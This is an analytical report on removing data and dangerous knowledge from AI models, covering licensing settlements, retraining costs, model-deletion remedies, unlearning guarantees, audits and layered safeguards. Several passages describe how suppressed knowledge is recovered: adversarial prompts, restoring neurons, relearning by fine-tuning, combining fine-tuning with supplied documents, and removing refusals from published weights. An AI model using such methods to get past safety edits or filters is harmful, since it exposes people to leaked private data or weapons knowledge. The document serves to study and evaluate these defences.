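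Smaller models and fewer users are a more likely reason for the low cost of music models than the simplicity of music. Suno's chief executive, Mikey Shulman, told The Information some years ago that audio models tend to need about as much computing as text models.

Cost probably wasn't the only reason. Suno's models learn only from music, and three companies own much of the commercially valuable music. Warner could therefore offer Suno a large share of the data for a replacement model, which no single newspaper or blogger can offer OpenAI. Warner's artists and songwriters also receive part of Suno's subscription revenue. Suno was going to build a better model anyway, so the settlement mostly changed what went into it. The old models stayed on sale for more than nine months after the deal.

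Udio, a rival music generator, made similar promises but has moved more slowly. It settled with Universal in October 2025, when Universal Music Group (2025) announced a platform for 2026 that would use only authorised and licensed music. Warner followed, and Udio says both licences allow it to train new models. PPC Land reports that Udio would meanwhile keep its existing product available inside a "walled garden", with filters and fingerprinting. The walled garden keeps users from taking what they make off the platform, and fingerprinting helps Udio recognise songs.

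In July 2026 Udio was still strengthening those restrictions. Advanced Television's *Udio chooses BuyDRM to protect AI music platform* (2026) describes a system Udio had bought to protect its streams against copying. In September, Warner's chief executive still listed Udio among the partners whose platforms had yet to launch, according to Axios' *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters set to grow* (2026). For most of a year, then, the labels accepted a restriction on outputs in return for a promised model. A low training cost makes replacing a model affordable but not necessarily quick, since Udio's models are presumably cheap to train too.

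### When a model crosses a danger threshold

Developers have responded to hazardous knowledge mainly with safeguards around the finished model. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with classifiers for biological and chemical weapons. That July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a computer, as highly capable in biology. It had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm, but it turned on the stronger safeguards as a precaution and released the product. In August, Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think with extra protections after the model reached an early-warning level for help with weapons of mass destruction.

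The same summer, OpenAI had already filtered its open-weight model's pretraining data when it delayed the model for more testing. No frontier developer appears to have announced retraining a finished base model because of a test for dangerous capabilities.

Cost explains most of developers' choices. Filtering 42 trillion tokens before training would cost about $440,000, while retraining from scratch after discovering the problem would cost $800 million and take 84 days. A developer that finds dangerous knowledge in a finished model will therefore add classifiers, which it would probably need even after retraining, and perhaps improve the filter for its next model.

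Retraining might also fail to remove enough harmful knowledge. Anthropic's experiment with filtering out text about weapons, described earlier, removed only part of it. A developer could spend $800 million and find that the new model still crosses the threshold. The new model would also lack knowledge that vaccine researchers and doctors pay for.

One advantage of cheap safeguards is that developers can use them before they have conclusive evidence that a model is dangerous. OpenAI could act on a suspicion in July 2025 because it didn't have to discard a model. If retraining were the only permitted response, developers would have a strong reason to demand conclusive evidence before admitting that a model was dangerous, and they run many of the tests themselves.

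### Who gains from the weaker standards

A customer can't tell by looking at a model's weights whether the developer has removed something. A retrained model and a filtered one may give the same answers to every ordinary question, so a developer that spent $800 million on retraining can't easily charge more than one that bought a filter. The economist George Akerlof described a similar problem with used cars in 1970. Buyers who can't recognise a good car won't pay extra for one, which discourages people from selling good cars.

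Regulators have the same difficulty, which lowers the expected penalty. Suppose a company with a turnover of $50 billion risks the GDPR's maximum fine of 4%, or $2 billion. Retraining for $800 million would pay for itself only if it reduced the chance of that fine by at least 40 percentage points. The company knows that a regulator has little reason to impose such a fine after seeing the address disappear from ChatGPT.

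Much of the remaining risk also falls on people other than the developer. If a filter fails and someone's address leaks, that person is harmed, and the developer may face a complaint. If a classifier for biological weapons fails, the victims may never have used the product. A developer that retrained voluntarily would bear the full cost of protecting these people, and its competitors would gain ground during the months its chips were busy retraining.

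Once a developer has published a model's weights, it has almost no incentive to correct the model. It can't recall the copies, so an expensive corrected version would protect few people and bring in no revenue. The incentive is strong before release, because a mistake would be permanent and publicly associated with the developer. This helps explain why OpenAI was willing to delay its open-weight model but released ChatGPT agent with safeguards it could adjust later.

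Many claimants don't much want retraining either. The publishers in *Concord* said they weren't seeking it, and Warner now earns more when Suno's models are popular. For a record label, the threat of removal is mainly useful in negotiating a licence. Someone who wants their home address removed has nothing to license and can't afford a long lawsuit, so they get whatever the company offers through its request form.

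Business customers push somewhat in the other direction. They can't inspect a model's weights, but they can ask where its training data came from. Eran Kahana, a lawyer whom Andrews interviewed, warns that a company could build an expensive product on a supplier's model and lose it if a court orders the supplier to destroy the model. Customers who take this risk seriously will prefer suppliers with licences and good records of their data. That preference rewards developers for choosing data carefully before training, but it does much less for people who want their data removed from an existing model.

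### Whether to destroy the model

The Federal Trade Commission has ordered companies to delete models in several privacy cases. Model deletion would change these incentives because the company would lose the model regardless of its filters. *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) explains why many lawyers and officials support model deletion and why it could go badly wrong.

One argument for deleting a trained model is that a company required to erase only the data keeps the most valuable thing it made with that data. Fines may not deter a rich company, which can treat them as a cost of doing business. Samuel Levine, then a senior FTC official, defended model deletion on the principle that companies should not profit from illegal data practices. Some scholars want to give individuals a legal right to model deletion.

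Wilf-Townsend accepts these advantages but objects to what he calls a "no bad bytes" rule, under which a developer must destroy a model trained on any unlawful data. The FTC's orders apply regardless of how much the data contributed, whether the company knew it was unlawful, or what the model is worth. Under that rule, a developer would have to destroy a model over 40 web pages that account for about 76 cents of an $800 million training run, even if the model had never output the address.

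Officials sometimes call the remedy "algorithmic disgorgement". Disgorgement makes a wrongdoer give up gains, and Wilf-Townsend points out that the law requires those gains to be proportionate and to have come from the wrong. A model that would have been just as good without the unlawful data doesn't meet that test.

Wilf-Townsend largely accepts that the FTC has used deletion sensibly so far, in cases that involved smaller and more specialised systems. But he worries that private claimants, who have no duty to be restrained, have begun to ask for it too. If a court ordered the company from the earlier example to delete its model, it would lose $2.8 billion in revenue during an 84-day retraining run and pay another $800 million for the run. Even a 1% chance of such an order would make it worth paying $36 million to settle, however small the original harm.

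A harder objection is that proportionality could best protect the companies that collect the most data. If courts compare each person's data with the whole training set, a company that takes data from everyone is safer than one that takes it from a few thousand people, because each person's contribution is negligible. Wilf-Townsend's proposal partly answers this, because he wants courts to consider how culpable the company was, how deletion would affect the claimant, the company and third parties, and whether a narrower remedy would work. Culpability would count against a company that knowingly took data from millions of people, even if no single person's data mattered much. But a court would have to hear those people's claims together to see the full extent of the wrong.

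By those factors, Suno's old models were much stronger candidates for deletion than a language model whose training data includes 40 unlawful pages. The models got their value from recordings, and Universal and Sony say that they owned millions of them. But the court hasn't ruled on Suno's argument that US law permits such training, so Suno's culpability is still undecided.

Some orders already require deletion only where it is technically feasible. Andrews notes that the FTC set this condition when it ordered Ring to delete products derived from customers' recordings. The exception avoids absurd results, but a developer of large models could claim that deletion is infeasible for almost any individual's data, and supporters of deletion would then have gained very little.

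The loss from deletion also depends on when it happens. By the earlier estimates, an equally good replacement for an $800 million model would cost only about $180 million a year later. A court could let a company keep its model until the next one is ready, require it to leave the data out of the new model, and take the profits earned in the meantime. Third parties who depend on the model would lose little. Supporters of deletion would object that people stay exposed during the wait, which matters more when the model contains a home address or information about a weapon than when it contains a song. Suno's settlement with Warner followed roughly this course, but with a licence instead of a court calculating the profits.

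## What each removal standard can guarantee

What a developer can promise after a removal demand depends on whether it retrained the model or patched it. *AI model disgorgement* (Achille, Kearns and colleagues, 2024) sorts removal methods by the guarantee they give. Retraining, or deleting a shard of data along with the model trained on it, gives a deterministic guarantee, which lets the developer state categorically that the data did not affect the model. Weight edits and differential privacy give only a probabilistic guarantee that any remaining effect is zero or negligible in a statistical sense. All the researchers had positions at Amazon Web Services, which sells AI models and would gain if courts accepted the weaker guarantee, but they are frank about its limits.

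A probabilistic guarantee can still be strong. Suppose an observer tries to tell whether a certain document influenced a model, and accepts a 5% risk of wrongly saying yes. Under differential privacy, the observer's chance of correctly saying yes is at most

e^ε × 5% + δ

With ε at 1 and δ close to zero, this is about 14%, so the observer learns little. With ε at 10, the formula gives far more than 100%, so the guarantee is meaningless. The usual edits to large language models have no known ε because the proofs work only for simpler models, so developers have to rely on test results.

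The table gives the strongest guarantee a developer could truthfully make under each removal standard, using the example of the person whose home address appears on 40 web pages.

| Removal standard | Strongest true sentence |
|---|---|
| Exact removal | "We trained this model without the 40 pages on this list." |
| Approximate unlearning | "We edited this model, and it did not reveal the address in the tests described here." |
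| Output suppression | "Our service blocks the address in every form we have listed, for as long as we run the filter." |
| Exclusion from the next model | "We have deleted the 40 pages and will not train on them again. The current model is unchanged." |

Exclusion can come close to exact removal once a new model has replaced the old one, but not if the developer built the new model by continuing to train the old weights.

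### A clean history and a safe model

Exact removal answers most complaints about how a developer used someone's data, such as a publisher's complaint that the developer copied its books, or a person's usual complaint that it collected and used their details without a valid reason. Copyright law generally lets people produce something similar independently, so a developer whose model never trained on a song has a good defence if the model happens to write a similar tune.

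A safety claim is about what people can do with a system, regardless of its training data, and exact removal does not guarantee anything about that. Achille and colleagues point out that a model may still produce outputs similar to the data that was removed, and they do not regard this as a fault. Some text is the likely answer to a prompt even if the model has never seen it.

Experiments support this. As described earlier, Liu and colleagues deleted every exact copy of certain passages and retrained their models, which could still complete many of them. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes a similar test on a model with about a billion weights. The researchers removed every exact copy of 1,000 memorised passages from the pretraining data, and the resulting model could still complete a significant fraction of them.

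Liu and colleagues also showed that someone could do this deliberately. They built fine-tuning datasets that shared no long stretch of text with a chosen passage, and the models still learned to complete it word for word. This worked for six passages. Building such a dataset requires knowing the passage in advance, so it is unlikely to happen by accident. But a developer that defines "without the document" as "without an exact copy" could sign the first sentence in the table and still have a model that recites the document.

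A user or a search tool can supply hazardous knowledge that was filtered out of the training data, and the filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained could use it. This is a realistic situation because most commercial chatbots can search the web. Circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's activations on dangerous text, helped where filtering didn't, and the two worked best together. However, none of the defences tested in the study withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied documents.

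For some material, it matters whether a model was trained on it, even if the model's outputs are harmless. Bogen and colleagues give the example of child sexual abuse material, which is illegal to hold. Removing it from the training data may be necessary, but they add that removal is not sufficient, since a model could generate such material by combining other things it has learned.

### Six methods and two forgotten authors

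A developer that edits its model can offer only test results, whose value depends on how hard the tests are. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026), a study by Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, compared ordinary tests with adversarial ones. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on the 200 invented authors in TOFU, then used six methods to make it forget two, 10 or 20 of them. Four of the methods edit the model, while the other two leave its weights alone and add material to the prompt.

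The main score, forget quality, is the p-value of a test that compares the model with one trained without the forgotten authors. A score near 1 means the test detected no difference in how the two models rate right and wrong answers. Three of the editing methods scored between 0.919 and 0.999 at every size of forget set. The prompt methods scored 0.27 and 0.41 for two authors but less than 0.01 for 20, which is discouraging for a developer that expects demands to accumulate. Part of that drop may come from the larger number of questions, because the same difference is easier to detect with 400 questions than with 40.

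The researchers then tested the four edited models with 40 questions about the two authors the models were meant to forget, asking each question through eight kinds of adversarial prompt. They used a separate language model to check whether each answer revealed the information.

| Model | Forget quality | Adversarial tests that recovered information |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | – | 87.5% |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
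| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO, which also rewards plausible alternative answers | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |

The model with an almost perfect score still leaked in about three-quarters of the tests, only 13 percentage points less than an unedited model.

These rates probably overstate the problem. In the study's main example, the SimNPO model correctly gives Kuwait City as the birthplace of an author named Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, which anyone might guess from the name. Gupta and colleagues give no recovery rate for a model that had never learned about these authors, so it isn't clear how many successes were guesses. The judge was also unreliable. One of the researchers checked ten answers and agreed with the judge on seven. In two of the other three, the judge had counted a wrong answer as a leak.

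Guessing can't explain everything, though, because the model edited with NPO repeated word for word a 27-word sentence about how another author's parents had influenced his style. At least some of the supposedly forgotten text was therefore still in the weights.

The study covers one small model and two fictional people, and the results could be better or worse for a frontier model and a real address. The results also depended heavily on how the researchers asked. Plain questions in seven other languages recovered information in only 2.95% of tests. The researchers scored these tests by counting words shared with a reference answer, which may miss some correct answers in other languages, and they warn against comparing the figure directly with the adversarial rates.

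Passing every test doesn't prove that a model will never leak. If 10,000 randomly chosen prompts produce no leak, the developer can be 95% confident that the leak rate for such prompts is below about 3 in 10,000. A service that answers a billion similar prompts could still leak about 300,000 times. The estimate also doesn't cover attackers, because they wouldn't choose prompts at random.

### Hidden knowledge and relearning

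Shone and Dunlap (2026), working at Anthropic, looked inside public models that others had edited to forget material useful for hacking. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they concluded that most of the editing methods appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

Some of these models did little better than chance at choosing among four lettered answers. The researchers then compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the answers. By this measure, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before the edit, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. In several models, the researchers restored a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state, and some of the suppressed answers ranked first again.

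Restoring neurons in this way requires the original model, and anyone who has that model can get the knowledge from it directly. The experiment therefore shows that the knowledge survived the edit, but it is weaker evidence of how easily someone without that model could recover it. *Erase or Hide?* similarly concludes that widely used methods leave the knowledge in place and create neurons that counteract it.

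If the knowledge is only hidden, a little further training should bring it back. Researchers have repeatedly found this effect, which they call relearning. In *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026), gradient ascent lowered an 8-billion-weight model's score on biology questions related to weapons from 64.8% to 38.9%. After 25 steps of further training on 100 examples, the score was back at 61.0%. The paper's own method slowed the recovery, but the score still reached 58.4% after 100 steps, compared with 64.5% for the gradient ascent model after the same number of steps. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues withstood up to 10,000 steps, although the models and the training differed too much for an exact comparison.

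A model can also appear to resist relearning because the edit damaged it. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) retrained 11 edited versions of another 8-billion-weight model in this way. The version edited with RMU regained 27 percentage points of accuracy on the forgotten subjects. Some other versions recovered very little, but only because the edit had ruined their general abilities. A developer that reports good resistance to relearning should therefore also report the model's other scores.

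Newer methods resist relearning better but do not prevent it. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) finds that, among models that had forgotten equally well, its method left less knowledge to recover. *BLADE* (2026) removes almost all signs of the forgotten authors in a TOFU test, but the model is still vulnerable to retraining on them. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) finds that enough further training recovered the knowledge for every method tested, so it is more useful to compare how long recovery took.

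How much relearning matters depends on what someone needs to do it. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), a secret returned within three training steps on text that contained it, but fifty steps on other text from the same field did not restore it. This is fairly reassuring for the home address, since anyone who can train the model on the address already knows it.

Removing a whole subject is different because relearning part of it may bring back the rest. In a 2024 experiment described by 凤凰网, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger trained edited models on some of the facts they were supposed to have forgotten. They then tested the models on other facts that nobody could infer from the first group, and accuracy returned to 88% of its level before the edits. Someone who trains such a model on a few textbooks might therefore recover knowledge that the textbooks don't contain.

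### What an outsider can verify

Extracting the removed address from a model proves that removal failed. Proving that removal succeeded is much harder, and Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that it can never be done from the weights alone.

Their argument starts from the training step, in which the program calculates an adjustment for each document in a small batch and applies the average. In a model with a single weight, two documents with adjustments of 2 and 4 give an average of 3, and so do two with adjustments of 1 and 5. A dishonest developer could train on the first batch and later claim to have used the second. Real models have far too many weights for such an exact match, but Thudi and colleagues found substitute batches that came very close for standard models and datasets.

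The same weights can therefore come from training with or without a given document. Thudi and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to define removal by how close an edited model is to a retrained one. By that definition, a developer could sometimes "unlearn" a document without changing the model. A developer can meaningfully claim only that it followed a certain procedure, so an auditor should check the procedure.

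If the developer keeps a training log of the batches, settings and regular checkpoints, an auditor can repeat the training from one checkpoint and see whether it leads to the next. But different chips round numbers differently, so the auditor has to accept small discrepancies, and a forged batch may produce a result within that tolerance. The auditor can therefore use the log to show that the listed documents plausibly produced the model, but not to strictly prove that the developer never used another document.

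Abdullah X's replay system leaves less room for forgery because it reproduced every weight exactly, though so far only on a single chip. A developer could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its log as soon as training ends, so that it could not later rewrite the log to hide a page someone had complained about.

Checking a log for a frontier model would be expensive. If the developer of the $800 million model had saved 100 evenly spaced checkpoints, repeating the training from one checkpoint to the next would cost about $8 million. If the 40 pages were scattered at random and the developer had falsified the log to hide them, that stretch would have about a one-in-three chance of including at least one. To be 95% sure of including one, the auditor would have to repeat eight stretches, at a cost of $64 million, and might still miss a good forgery. Thudi and colleagues suggest verifiable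 computation, which uses cryptographic techniques to prove that a program ran as claimed. Such a proof would not reveal any other pages that the developer's search had missed.

Auditors of edited models need a test that doesn't require a retrained model for comparison. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) criticizes definitions of removal that depend on a retrained model and proposes a statistical test of independence instead. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) compares the model's internal activations before and after the edit. This requires the developer to keep a copy of the original model, which still contains the material that was supposed to be removed.

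Developers can also adapt an edit to an audit. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) adds a step that raised the audit scores of three editing methods by more than 0.30 on a scale that ends at 1. The higher scores may reflect better removal, but a developer could also train a model to pass a known audit without removing anything, so auditors would be wise to keep some tests secret. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026), which audits 398 edited models, includes an experiment with models trained specifically to suppress what the audit detects.

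### Hosted models and published weights

A developer can keep a promise to block an address only while it controls the system. A company that hosts its own model can update its filters, watch for suspicious series of questions, close accounts and refuse to let customers fine-tune the model on certain subjects. Suppression is still imperfect. Bogen and colleagues argue that a filter can't anticipate everything people might do with an answer, because an answer that is harmless in one setting can help someone do harm in another.

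Once a developer publishes a model's weights, users can run it without the filters, train it on whatever they like, and remove its tendency to refuse. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues counted more than 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has removed their refusals. People have downloaded some of them millions of times. Removing refusals doesn't restore knowledge that a model never had, but it makes any remaining knowledge easier to reach.

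| Removal standard | Model that the developer hosts | Model with published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Exact removal | Users can still supply the material in a prompt or through a search tool | Users can also train the model on the material, though this may take a lot of data |
| Approximate unlearning | The developer can restrict fine-tuning and repair the edit if it fails | Users can often reverse the edit with a small amount of training |
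| Output suppression | The developer can update the filter | Users can leave the filter out |
| Exclusion from the next model | The developer can withdraw the old model | Old copies stay in circulation |

Open models also limit what a company can achieve by suppressing dangerous knowledge in its hosted model. O'Brien and colleagues wrote in 2025 that open models tended to trail the best closed ones by only six to twelve months. If that gap persists, suppression delays access to that knowledge by perhaps a year, unless the developers of open models also keep it out. The guarantee for a hosted model also depends partly on the company's computer security, because anyone who steals the model's weights can run it without the filters on the company's servers.

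### Whether layers of patches are enough

Because patching is much cheaper than retraining, most removal claims will depend on continued testing and on control over who can use or modify the model. A statement about which documents went into a training run stays true, but a statement about the model's behaviour can become false if the developer fine-tunes the model again, connects it to a search tool or runs its classifiers at lower effort to save money. A better attack can also make it false, even if the model hasn't changed.

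Supporters of layered patches can reply that an attacker has to get past every layer. Suppose an edited model leaks in 75% of adversarial attempts, a classifier misses 5% of the leaks, and account monitoring fails to stop 20% of those. If the layers fail independently, only 0.75% of attempts succeed. Layers can also guard against dangerous documents that a user supplies, which retraining can't do. For a hosted model, the developer can strengthen any layer that proves weak.

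Limited evidence suggests that different patches fail on different questions. Gupta and colleagues compared which questions made each edited model leak and found weak correlations between methods, from about −0.02 to 0.29. But they tested each edit separately, and combining patches that fail independently helps little when each one leaks often. If the NPO and SimNPO models leaked independently, both would still leak in about 54% of tests.

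The opposing argument is that layers often share a weakness. In the example above, if the attempts that get past the classifier also get past the edit and the monitoring, the success rate is 5% instead of 0.75%. Repeated attempts increase the risk even more. At 0.75% per attempt, 100 independent attempts have a 53% chance of at least one success, and at 5% per attempt, success is almost certain. Good monitoring would stop many people before their hundredth attempt, but it would have to recognise them each time they opened a new account.

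How much this matters depends on the harm. For one person's address in a hosted chatbot, layered patches are probably good enough. A leak can be serious for that person, but usually only a few people see it, and the developer can fix the filter quickly. For knowledge that could help someone start an epidemic, even one success may be unacceptable. Filtering the training data adds another layer, the only one of these that has held up against extensive fine-tuning of published weights. It still wouldn't justify promising that the model is safe, because the filtered models could use information from documents they were given.

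Layers of patches also can't satisfy a claim about the data's history. The Munich court held that a model's weights can contain a song, as can its answers. A songwriter who proves that their song is in the weights has a claim against the developer even if every filter works.
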